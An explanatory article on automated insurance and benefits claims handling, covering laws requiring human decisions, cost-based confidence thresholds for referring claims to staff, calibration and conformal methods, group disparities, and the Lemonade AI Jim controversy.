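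Companies could easily avoid Article 22 if any human involvement exempted a decision from it. The Court of Justice of the European Union made avoiding it harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, it gave her only general information, arguing that it merely produced scores and that lenders made the decisions.

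The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the decision properly. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA said it made no decision.

The reasoning also applies to fraud scores. Suppose an outside company scores claims, and an insurer refuses 98 of every 100 that score above 80. A handler signs each refusal, but the score in practice determines the outcome, so the scoring company may have made an automated decision under Article 22. If handlers investigate those claims and pay half of them, the argument that the score is an automated decision is much weaker. The court ruled on credit scores that one company passes to another, and it is less certain how far the ruling extends to a model used within a single insurer.

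Colorado's regulators considered a similar test. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an October draft that presumed a tool had influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the decision matched it, though the company could rebut the presumption. The draft's test applies to one decision at a time, whereas the European one depends on how the recipient generally uses the score. A single match may only mean that the software and the handler were both right.

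### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on uses that it classes as high-risk. In public benefits, these include systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. In insurance, the high-risk category covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. It excludes ordinary property and motor claims. It also excludes a private health insurer's claims software, unless the insurer uses it to assess risk or set prices.

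For the listed uses, developers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the organization using it must assign competent staff to oversee it. These duties do not require a person to decide each case, so a benefit agency could still approve or refuse applications automatically where other laws permit it. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date for these uses to December 2, 2027.

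### Four cases that are neither approved nor refused

If a law requires a person to decide only outright refusals, software can still pay part of a claim, ask for more documents, leave the claim pending for months, or close it because the claimant stopped replying. The table shows which of these actions each law treats as adverse. Several entries are inferences from the law's wording, since courts have rarely had to decide the question.

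| Law | Part payment or part approval | Request for documents | Long delay | Closed after no reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Maryland, Nebraska | Yes, as a modification | Only if it delays care | Yes | Not named |
| Texas | Yes, for the part refused | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Arizona | Probably, for the part refused | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Colorado, health law | Probably, for the part refused | Not named | Not named | Not named |
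| Colorado, general law | Yes, if the reduction is material | Not named | Only as a result of worse terms | Possibly, as a termination |
| Medicare Advantage | Yes | Not in itself | Yes, after the deadline | Yes, if the deadline passes without a decision |
| GDPR | Yes, if the effect is significant | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |

Partial approval is the easiest case. If a physician requests 20 sessions of physiotherapy and the software approves 10, it has modified the request, and California forbids software to do that on medical grounds. The Medicare Advantage rules require the plan to use a qualified reviewer because the decision is partially adverse.

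A request for documents is harder to classify because it can have different causes. Software may request a missing signature, or it may request another scan report because the case for treatment looks weak. The second request delays care on grounds of medical necessity, a decision California reserves for a clinician. The patient may receive the same letter either way, so an inspector could tell the two apart only if the system records the reason for the request.

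Even official descriptions of a law can mislead readers about delay. The Colorado General Assembly's *Health Care and Insurance Summaries of Major Legislation* (2026) describes the new health law as preventing AI alone from causing a "denial or delay" of coverage, but the enacted clause requires human approval only for a denial. A system that leaves a request unanswered for weeks doesn't violate that clause, though it may miss other deadlines.

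The Medicare Advantage rules have the best remedy for delay. If a plan misses the deadline for telling a member its decision, the failure counts as an adverse decision, which the member can appeal. The deadline for a standard prior authorization request is now seven days, although the plan can extend it in some circumstances. The rule doesn't require a physician to review the case when the deadline passes, and the right to appeal helps only members who know they have it.

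The largest gap in these laws is claims closed for lack of a reply. If software asks for a scan report, waits 30 days and closes the file, it records the reason as "missing information". A law that covers only refusals based on medical necessity may not apply, even though the patient gets no treatment. The GDPR is broader, because a closure that costs someone $1,300 can affect them as much as a refusal. But people who have stopped answering letters are unlikely to ask for human intervention.

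In the United States, older rules on fair claims handling protect people who make property claims. California's regulations, for example, give an insurer 40 days after receiving proof of a claim to accept or deny it, in whole or in part. If the insurer needs longer, it must explain why in writing and keep the claimant informed. These rules apply whether a handler or a program decides, so they can shorten the wait without requiring a person to decide.

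A legislature could cover all four cases by requiring a person to decide whenever a claim closes, or passes a deadline, without the claimant receiving everything they asked for. Germany's insurance exception already depends on whether the insurer granted the request. But claimants often ask for more than they are owed. If a policyholder submitted a $1,800 repair bill and forgot the $500 excess, a handler would have to review the subtraction before the insurer could pay the correct $1,300.

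## Routing by model confidence

Software can also send a claim to a person because it is unsure about the claim, even if the claim breaks no fixed rule and no law reserves it for staff. Allianz describes its automated claims handling this way. Customers upload a document such as a vet's invoice, and software converts the image into text. AI models then check fields such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy data. If the system is uncertain, Allianz sends the case to a human expert. Allianz gives this as a general description, then reports that software fully processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, so the description probably covers those claims.

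Allianz does not explain how the system measures uncertainty or how much uncertainty triggers a referral. The uncertainty could be about whether a smudged invoice reads €80 or €30, or about whether the policy covers the treatment on a clear invoice. To route claims by either kind of uncertainty, an insurer needs a confidence score and a threshold below which a claim goes to a person.

### Setting the threshold

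A low confidence threshold lets more mistakes through, while a high one sends staff more claims that the software would have decided correctly. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out the best compromise for pattern recognition systems that may decline to answer. Under Chow's rule, a system answers only if it is likely enough to be right, given how bad an error is compared with declining.

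In claims handling, declining means paying a person to review the claim, and that person will sometimes be wrong too. Let p be the probability that the model's decision is correct. The software should decide the claim when

(1 − p) × cost of error < cost of review + reviewer error rate × cost of error.

The left side is the average cost of letting the software decide, and the right side is the average cost of a referral. Dividing by the cost of an error and rearranging gives

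p > 1 − reviewer error rate − (cost of review ÷ cost of error).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a review costs $20, an error costs $400 and reviewers get 3% of claims wrong. The threshold is then 1 − 0.03 − 20/400 = 0.92. At that confidence, both routes cost an average of $32 per claim. The software has an 8% chance of making a $400 error, while a review costs $20 and leaves a 3% chance of the same error.

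If the error is a wrong denial that costs $2,000, the threshold rises to 0.96. The $2,000 has to include the claimant's losses, such as a month without a usable kitchen. A wrong denial usually saves the insurer money, so an insurer that counted only its own costs could use the formula to automate almost all denials.

The threshold is much lower for small claims. If an error costs only $30, the software should decide whenever p is above about 0.30, because preventing a $30 mistake rarely justifies a $20 review. This could justify automating small vet invoices even with a mediocre model.

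*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for a choice between two answers, where c is the cost of declining to answer. If c is 0.2, the system answers only when one answer has a probability above 0.8. In the $400 example, c is 0.08, made up of 0.05 for the reviewer's time and 0.03 for the reviewer's mistakes.

Some versions of the formula leave out the reviewer's mistakes. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes that the reviewer is always right, which would raise the threshold from 0.92 to 0.95. A claim with p at 0.93 would then go to a reviewer at an average cost of $32, although the software could have decided it for $28.

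The formula has other assumptions that may not hold:

- **A reviewer's error costs the same as the model's.** If a reviewer's mistakes cost only $200 each, perhaps because handlers notice and correct some of them, the threshold rises to 0.935.
- **Reviewers are equally accurate on every claim.** Referred claims tend to be the hard ones. If reviewers get 10% of those wrong, the threshold falls to 0.85.
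- **A review always costs the same.** After a storm, each referral also delays other claimants. If that delay adds $10 to the cost of a review, the threshold falls to 0.895.
- **The model's probability is accurate.** Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. Using a separate threshold for each class worked better on their remote-sensing images. An insurer could likewise set different thresholds for payments and denials, even if both kinds of error cost the same.

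### How many claims to automate

An insurer can test thresholds on past claims whose correct outcomes it knows. For each threshold, it calculates the automated share (the fraction of claims decided without a person) and the automated error rate (the fraction of those decisions that were wrong). Machine-learning researchers call these "coverage" and "selective risk". The table shows an invented test on 1,000 claims. The total cost is $400 for each wrong automatic decision plus $32 for each referral.

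| Threshold | Automated share | Wrong automatic decisions | Automated error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | $18,000 |
| 0.92 | 75% | 15 | 2.0% | $14,000 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 36 | 4.0% | $17,600 |
| None | 100% | 76 | 7.6% | $30,400 |

With a useful confidence score, most errors have low scores, so the error rate among automated claims stays low until the automated share is large. If the scores were random, the error rate would stay near 7.6% at every threshold. Two models with the same overall accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how many claims they can safely automate.

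The average error rate can stay low even when a lower threshold adds claims that cost more to automate than to refer. Lowering the threshold from 0.92 to 0.80 raises the average error rate only from 2% to 4%, but the software gets 21 of the 150 newly automated claims wrong, or 14%. Those errors cost $8,400, while referring the 150 claims would have cost $4,800.

The automated share alone is a poor measure of a system's quality, because an insurer can increase it at any time by lowering the confidence threshold.

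### Calibration

The formula requires the probability that an output is correct, but the software supplies only a score. Well-calibrated scores match observed accuracy, so about 90% of the outputs scored 0.9 are correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the scores shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If every score is 0.05 too high, a threshold of 0.92 automates claims where the probability of a correct output is as low as 0.87.

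To measure calibration, researchers group outputs into bands by score and compare each band's average score with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each band. Suppose the four groups of claims in the table have average scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.87 and 0.70. Their accuracies are 99%, 96%, 86% and 60%, so the gaps are 0, 1, 1 and 10 points, and the weighted average is 1.4 points. With a threshold of 0.92, the 10-point gap does no harm because those claims go to a person anyway. The same gap just above the threshold would be expensive because nobody would review those claims. The average can mislead an insurer because it doesn't show which scores have the large gap.

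The result also depends on how many bands the researcher chooses. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies mainly on the Brier score, which needs no bands. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. An answer given with a confidence of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model gets the best expected result by reporting its true probability of being correct.

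Good calibration is not enough for routing. A model that is right 92.4% of the time could give every claim a score of 0.924. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores couldn't separate easy claims from hard ones.

Confidence scores can also rank cases usefully without being accurate probabilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After an audit removed 13, the model tried the remaining 87. Its scores had an AUROC of 0.714, meaning that a randomly chosen success had a higher score than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores.

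An insurer can correct confidence scores that rank decisions well but are too high or too low. If decisions scored 0.99 are right 93% of the time, the insurer can treat 0.99 as 0.93. This correction doesn't help when right and wrong decisions receive the same scores.

### Learning to defer

A handler may be excellent at spotting slow leaks in photographs but poor at reading foreign vet invoices, so learning-to-defer methods estimate how likely the reviewer, as well as the model, is to be right about each case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the standard rule, which is to refer a case if the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be correct.

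That rule ignores the cost of a review, but an insurer can include it by using a different reviewer error rate for each kind of claim in the threshold formula. Suppose the model has a 0.90 chance of being right on each of two claims, a leak and a foreign invoice, and an error costs $400. If handlers misjudge 1% of leaks, the threshold is 0.94, so the leak should go to a handler. If they misread 10% of foreign invoices, the threshold is 0.85, so the software should decide the invoice claim.

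To train such a system, developers need past cases with both the correct answer and the reviewer's answer. Claims records often don't include both, because the handler's decision is usually the only outcome on file. If developers treat that decision as correct, they will train the system as if handlers never make mistakes.

Reviewers also change over time. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) notes that much of this research assumes the same reviewer during training and use. Even one person's accuracy can vary within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

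The paper's own method tracks whether the reviewer's recent decisions were correct and sends the reviewer fewer cases when their accuracy drops. It outperformed standard learning to defer in tests on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the reviewers were simulated. It also needs feedback on the reviewer's decisions, but a handler's mistake about a kitchen floor may be discovered months later on appeal, or never.

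### Getting a confidence score from a language model

A conventional classifier gives a probability for each possible decision, but a language model produces text, so developers have to obtain a confidence score in another way.

One option is to measure confidence with token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, a formula Mo and colleagues set out for their warranty claims model. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 give an answer a probability of about 0.87. But this is the probability of those exact words, not of a correct decision. The model may split its probability between "sudden leak" and "burst hose", even though both support the same decision. Asking for a one-word answer reduces this problem. Many commercial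 providers don't reveal token probabilities, though, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on human feedback distorts them.

Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model and needs only one request, but the number is itself generated text and may depend on how the developer words the question.

Another approach is to run the same claim several times and measure how often the answers agree. If nine of ten runs classify a leak as sudden, the score is 0.9. Ten runs take about ten times as much computing as one. This method can detect an unstable answer, but if the model misreads a smudged invoice the same way every time, all ten runs will give the same wrong amount.

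Finally, a second model can act as a judge, reading the claim and the proposed decision to estimate whether the decision is right. It may catch careless errors, but a judge with similar training may make the same mistakes, and its scores need calibrating. Judges can also escalate cases they are unsure about. *LEC* (2025) describes an earlier method called Trust or Escalate, which uses several model judges in sequence and guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. For claims, this would guarantee that level of agreement with handlers, even if the handlers are wrong.

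*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance prototype that combines confidence scores with other checks. A language model extracted facts from invented claim files, including workers' compensation cases. It gave confidence scores from 0 to 1 for each document, each category of facts and the extraction overall, and had to cite evidence for every fact. Two clinicians rated the accuracy of the extractions at 4 out of 5 or better in every category. The summary reports strong calibration, but the paper also lists comparing the scores with observed accuracy as a further control for live use. An insurer would need to make that comparison on its own claims before using the scores for routing.

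### What recent experiments found

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times. A human volunteer with internet access had one minute per question. The table shows some of the results.

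| | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of them, even though it answered 69% of the questions correctly, because the Brier score heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

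Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would be especially risky for routing. Nearly all its confidence scores were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the scores had little relationship to whether its answers were right. Raising the threshold would send more claims to human reviewers without removing many errors. Larger models were generally better calibrated, so an insurer that picks a small model to save money on simple claims should test its scores carefully. The test used short questions, not claim files, and companies have since released newer models, so its ranking is weak evidence of which model an insurer should choose today.

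A model that gives good scores may still decide poorly when to hand a case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models on four main tasks: predicting hotel cancellations, loan approvals, which Wikipedia comments people would call toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. In most runs, the prompt also included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases.

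The models behaved very differently when given the same accuracy information. The estimated accuracy at which a model would hand over half its cases was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the estimate was above 100%, so according to the fitted line, they would hand over most cases even at perfect accuracy. If an insurer relied on a prompt such as "refer difficult cases", replacing one model with another could greatly change its referral rate.

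The researchers estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy by removing the accuracy information and working backwards from how often the model handed cases over. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Averaging across types of case can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but the estimates for individual types of case ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

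The researchers then tried to improve the decisions by telling models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as a referral, which makes the correct confidence threshold 75%. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct routing decisions only from 62.0% to 63.9%, but letting it also reason at length before deciding raised the share to 78.8%. With both changes, GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 87.1%.

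Training Qwen3.5-9B to calculate the expected costs step by step brought its score close to 100%, including on the film task, which it had not seen in training. However, the prompt supplied the accuracy figure the calculation needed. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its overall score fell to about 84%. With the four-to-one cost ratio, it got only 48% to 68% of decisions right. The training taught the model to apply the formula, which a line of code can do more reliably, but not to estimate its own accuracy.

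*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training models to decline uncertain questions. These models appear to do better than models with a separate confidence threshold, but mostly because the training improves their answers. They are not much better at deciding when to decline. A separate threshold also lets an insurer change the referral rate without retraining the model.

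Agents can also hand over a task partway through. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) proposes that an agent should stop when the expected cost of continuing exceeds the expected cost of handing over. He proves a limit on how much worse this policy can do than one with perfect information. The limit depends on calibration, so he argues that better calibration matters more than a more sophisticated routing system.

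### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods can limit errors without assuming that a model's scores are accurate probabilities. They compare each new case with past cases whose correct answers are known.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) explains the method for decisions with two possible answers. For a claim that is either covered or not covered, the software tries each answer and measures how unusual the claim would look if that answer were correct. It calculates the fraction of cases that look at least as unusual, and keeps the answer if that fraction is above a chosen level, such as 5%. The software can decide the claim if it keeps exactly one answer, and refers the claim to a person if it keeps both or neither.

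With the level set at 5%, the method guarantees that the correct answer will be among those kept for 95% of claims. The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new claims is equally likely. Roughly, new claims must resemble the old ones. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though it will lead to many referrals.

The 95% guarantee applies to all claims, including those that go to a person. Suppose that, of 1,000 claims, the software keeps one answer for 600 and both answers for 400. The guarantee allows about 50 errors. One of the two answers must be right, so none of the errors can occur among the 400, and all 50 fall among the 600 automated claims. The automated error rate is therefore 8.3%, not 5%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers had calculated this rate incorrectly.

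Newer methods control the automated error rate directly. This is difficult because selecting cases can break exchangeability (*Selective Conformal Risk Control*, 2025), meaning that the automated claims are no longer a typical sample of all claims. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) presents a method that controls errors among the cases where the system trusts the model, even with a limited number of past cases.

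These guarantees vary in strength. Some methods keep the error rate below a limit with high probability, such as 95%. *LEC* keeps it below the limit only on average, which is less strict and usually lets the software decide more cases. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) offers a simpler method, but its theory relies on a large amount of past data. An ordinary confidence threshold doesn't generally provide any of these guarantees.

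In claims handling, exchangeability is most likely to fail after a major storm or a change in policy terms. An insurer that set its threshold using claims from a quiet spring can't rely on the guarantee for claims from an autumn flood. Bai and Jin's method can be adapted to some such changes. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring recent cases and recalculating the thresholds when the cases drift too far. The calculation takes little compute, but the insurer needs recent claims with reliable outcomes, which are scarce just after a disaster.

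### When confidence misleads

A threshold can't catch a wrong decision with a high confidence score. Lieberthal and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can miss an extraction that is coherent but incorrect. For example, a model might accurately read a repair quote that belongs to the flat next door. The best remedy is to compare the output with information from outside the model, as Allianz does when it checks invoice fields against policy data. An address check would catch the wrong quote whatever the score. An insurer can also always require human review of the most expensive decisions, and have staff check a random sample of high-confidence decisions to find errors the other measures missed.

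A model can also be confident but wrong about new kinds of claim. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. A good model should give a low confidence score to an ambiguous claim, such as a leak that might have been slow or sudden. But a model that has only seen boilers may treat a leak from a new type of heat pump as an ordinary boiler leak and give it a high score. An insurer can separately measure how closely a claim resembles those in the training data and refer unfamiliar ones to staff regardless of confidence. For a new product, it could send every claim to staff until it has enough outcomes to test the scores.

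A model may also be confident because a document is missing. If the file contains the photographs and the claimant's account but not the plumber's note, everything in it may point to a burst hose. A fixed rule can require the note before the software decides. Lieberthal and colleagues let their model answer "unknown" for some facts instead of guessing. Richardson and colleagues built underwriting agents that check whether a decisive fact is missing and look for it in simulated outside data. Their system's largest gains over simpler ones came in cases with missing information or several steps, though the applications were synthetic. A reviewer with the same incomplete file may do no better than the software, so requesting the document often makes more sense than referring the claim.

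Claimants might learn which descriptions get a claim paid automatically. Someone whose claim for a "damp floor" goes to a handler could withdraw it and report a "burst hose" instead. ffrench-Constant and colleagues have a similar concern that their benchmark could reveal where models make confident errors, so they keep its questions private. An insurer can likewise keep its scores private, save every version of a claim and refer resubmissions to a handler if key facts have changed. It can also refer some high-confidence claims at random, so that no wording guarantees automatic payment. Honest people correct their claims too, so a changed description should lead to a review rather than a denial.

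Confidence thresholds can also help some groups of claimants much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, demonstrated this on five datasets of images and text. They chose data in which models were known to learn misleading shortcuts. In one task, a model judging how two sentences were related could use negation words as a shortcut. Raising the threshold until the model answered only half the cases increased accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-performing group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, raising the threshold reduced accuracy in the worst group.

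A claims-handling model could learn to associate professional invoices with valid claims. It might then confidently deny valid claims from people who paid a neighbour in cash for repairs. Raising the confidence threshold would send many uncertain claims to human reviewers, but these denials would still be issued without review.

Jones and colleagues reduced the gap by training models to perform about equally well across groups before applying a threshold. This requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, and an insurer may not have that information or may not be allowed to use it.

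Later research also examines whose cases get referred. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that models are often more uncertain about under-represented groups, so declining to decide uncertain cases can widen existing disparities. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), however, found little difference by gender in models that predict students' performance, which declined 19% to 22% of cases in every gender category. The rate rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because the older students had harder questions.

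An insurer could set a maximum error rate for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) offers a conformal method for this, but cautions that a group with more model errors will receive fewer automatic decisions. In claims handling, people in that group would wait longer for their money. The insurer could give their claims priority in the review queue while it improves the model, which would shorten the wait without allowing more errors.

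## Telling which kind of routing a system uses

Most systems route some claims by fixed rules and others by the model's judgement. Lemonade's claims bot, AI Jim, seems to use both. According to Lemonade's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2020), filed before the insurer first sold shares to the public, the bot passes a claim to staff if it is "not authorized to settle" the claim or if it "identifies concerns". A limit on authority sounds like a fixed rule, and identifying concerns like a model's judgement. Singh and Bhowmick's underwriting prototype also combines hard stops with a confidence threshold.

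Companies can also add fixed rules to a chatbot they already run. KnowledgeOwl's *AI chatbot improvement*, a product note from June 2026, explains how customers can set the company's chatbot to send anyone who writes "speak to a human" straight to a contact form.

A system can use both kinds of routing, so it makes more sense to ask what determined a particular claim's route. There are two ways to test this.

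### The confidence test and the reading test

An auditor who can rerun the routing step on saved claims can use the confidence test, which changes only the confidence score and keeps the recorded facts and the model's proposed decision the same. For example, the auditor might run the $1,800 kitchen floor claim once with a score of 0.99 and again with 0.50. If the software decides the claim at 0.99 but a handler gets it at 0.50, confidence affects the route. If the route is the same at every score, something else determines it.

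The result depends on which claims the auditor picks. If every claim over $2,000 goes to a handler whatever its score, an auditor who tried only a $2,400 claim would miss a confidence threshold that applies to smaller ones. It is better to start with claims that break no known rule. The auditor can then try claims just above each limit to check that a high score doesn't get them past it.

The reading test checks whether a rule depends on the model for its facts. The auditor changes something the model extracted, for example by replacing $1,800 with $180, and leaves the documents and the confidence score the same. If the route changes, the rule relies on the model's reading. The change has no effect if the rule takes the amount from a box the claimant filled in.

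The courier firm's application in scenario CA-S06 shows why an auditor needs both tests. Its hard stop gives the same result at any confidence score, but a language model extracted the count of violations, and a different count could change the route.

### Four hard cases

The table applies both tests to four conditions that are difficult to classify, with a simple one in the first row for comparison.

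| Condition | Route changes with confidence alone? | Route changes with the model's reading alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy inactive on the date the claimant entered | No | No |
| $500 limit on an amount the model extracted | No | Yes |
| Fraud score above a fixed cut-off | Yes, if the fraud score counts as confidence | Yes, if a model extracts the facts behind it |
| Rules that depend on a category the model picks | No | Yes |
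| Prompt that tells an agent when to refer | Probably | Probably |

If the model reads the $1,800 repair quote as $180, the claim stays below the $500 limit and no handler sees it. The limit is still a fixed rule, but it applies to the amount the model read. An insurer can partly solve this by having the payment function check the limit again, against the amount about to be sent. This prevents a misreading from causing an automatic payment above $500, which protects the insurer from overpaying, but it doesn't help a claimant whose $1,800 loss was recorded as $180.

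A rule that refers every claim with a fraud score above 80 routes claims by the model's judgement. The threshold is fixed, but so is an ordinary confidence threshold. A score of 90 is the model's estimate that something is wrong with the claim, and the same claim would not be referred if the model had scored it 70. The distinction is less clear when the score is simple. If staff wrote a table that adds 20 points for a policy bought last week and 30 for a missing receipt, anyone can work out in advance which claims it will refer, so it can reasonably be called a fixed rule. A formula that software fitted to thousands of past claims may also give the same score every time, but few people could predict that score from the file.

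Assigning a claim to the wrong category can do more harm than getting its amount wrong, because it can switch off several rules at once. Suppose an insurer automates water damage claims up to $2,000 and sends every injury claim to staff. If a leak brings down part of a ceiling, which hits the claimant on the shoulder, and the model files the claim under "water damage", the injury rule never runs. The insurer could avoid this by running the injury rule on every claim, whatever its category, and asking claimants whether anyone was hurt.

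An agent that follows a prompt such as "refer claims above $500" may not produce a score for the auditor to change. The auditor can instead run the same claim 20 times, or reword the claimant's letter without changing any facts. If the route varies, the model is deciding it. If the route stays the same, that is only weak evidence of a fixed rule, because an unusual letter may still change it. Another useful check is to replace the model and keep the prompt, since the models in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments differed considerably in how readily they made referrals.

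### The Lemonade dispute

Lemonade told investors in its 2020 filing that AI Jim could pay or decline claims without staff, but few people outside the industry seem to have objected until the following May.

On May 24, 2021, the company boasted on Twitter that its AI analysed claimants' videos for signs of fraud and could pick up "non-verbal cues". Many readers took this to mean that software judged whether people looked honest. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who collects examples of "AI snake oil", sarcastically thanked the company.

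Two days later the company deleted the tweets and published a blog post. Lemonade (2021) explained that "non-verbal cues" was a bad description of facial recognition, which it used to flag claims the same person had filed under different identities. Human investigators then reviewed the flagged claims. The company also promised in the post that AI would never reject claims. Vanian (2021) reported in *Insurance firm Lemonade backtracks on claims it uses A.I* that a spokesperson conceded writing the tweet had been wrong.

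Rachel Metz, a technology writer at CNN, pointed out that the promise didn't seem to match the filing. The later explanation, that the chatbot rejects claims by rules, comes from a CNN Business article from the same week (also available from KTVZ as *This $5 billion insurance company likes to talk up its AI*). Lemonade spokeswoman Yael Wissner-Levy told CNN that "AI Jim" was a "branded term" for the company's claims automation and that parts of it did not use AI. Preset rules checked, for example, whether the customer had an active policy and whether the claim was for less than the deductible.

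Mind Matters later combined several of her answers to CNN into one quotation without naming CNN, so the explanation reads like a prepared statement. In the original, she mentioned rejection by rules only after CNN asked how customers should tell AI from simple automation in a product with AI in its name. She accepted that the branding was confusing "in this context".

Tim Bixby, the company's finance chief, gave similar examples in an interview for Claims Journal's *Lemonade’s Tweet About AI-Driven Fraud Detection Sparks Public Relations Crisis* (2021). He said some policies had not yet taken effect and some losses were smaller than the deductible. The article also quotes a milder version of the filing, which mentions handling claims "without any human involvement" but not declining them. It attributes the quotation to the June 2020 document, but the quoted text includes a figure for September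 30, 2020, so it must come from a later one.

The company's main statements are consistent if "AI Jim" is a brand name for a mixture of programs. A chatbot doesn't have to use AI. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in consumer finance* distinguishes chatbots that follow decision trees or keywords from more complex ones. On this reading, AI Jim would use ordinary code to reject a claim if the policy had not started, and any claim that AI flagged as suspicious would go to a person. The filing and the promise would then both be true, though the filing's wording was misleading.

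Input's view that the statements contradict each other is a fair objection to the company's marketing. But the statements contradict each other about how the system works only if everything under the AI Jim name is AI, which Wissner-Levy denied.

The statements could also conflict in a way her explanation doesn't address. Suppose the kitchen floor claimant describes an $1,800 loss in a video, and a model transcribes it as $180. A preset rule then rejects the claim because the amount is below the policy's $500 deductible. The company could say that a rule made the decision, but the claimant lost the money because of an AI error. Neither Wissner-Levy nor Bixby said whether the deductible rule used an amount the customer typed or one a model extracted. They also gave examples of the rules that can reject a claim, rather than a full list.

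Other accounts are harder to reconcile. A Recode article that Low (2021) reposted says without qualification that AI Jim doesn't deny claims, which is wrong if the chatbot uses rules to reject some. Wissner-Levy also told CNN that AI did not approve claims. But Claims Journal (2017) reported that AI Jim ran 18 anti-fraud algorithms before approving a claim, and a Society of Actuaries newsletter describes a bot that pays if it finds nothing suspicious. Gary Smith, the economist who wrote the Mind Matters article, asked whether those 18 algorithms were just checkboxes. The company has kept their details private, but its filing says machine learning found links that helped it avoid fraud losses. If any of the 18 used machine learning, a model helped decide which claims the software paid.

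The consistent reading is probably right about inactive policies, since an insurer already has the start date in its records. The published statements don't establish whether it is also right about losses below the deductible. A lawsuit that followed in August didn't address that question. The claimant accused the company of unlawfully collecting biometric data (Hilton, 2021, *Lemonade Accused Of Illegally Collecting Consumer Data In New Lawsuit*).

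### Are fixed rules safer than confidence?

Lemonade cited non-determinism and bias as its reasons for not using AI to reject claims. Concluding that rules should reject them instead also requires assuming that the facts the rules use are correct, which the company didn't state.

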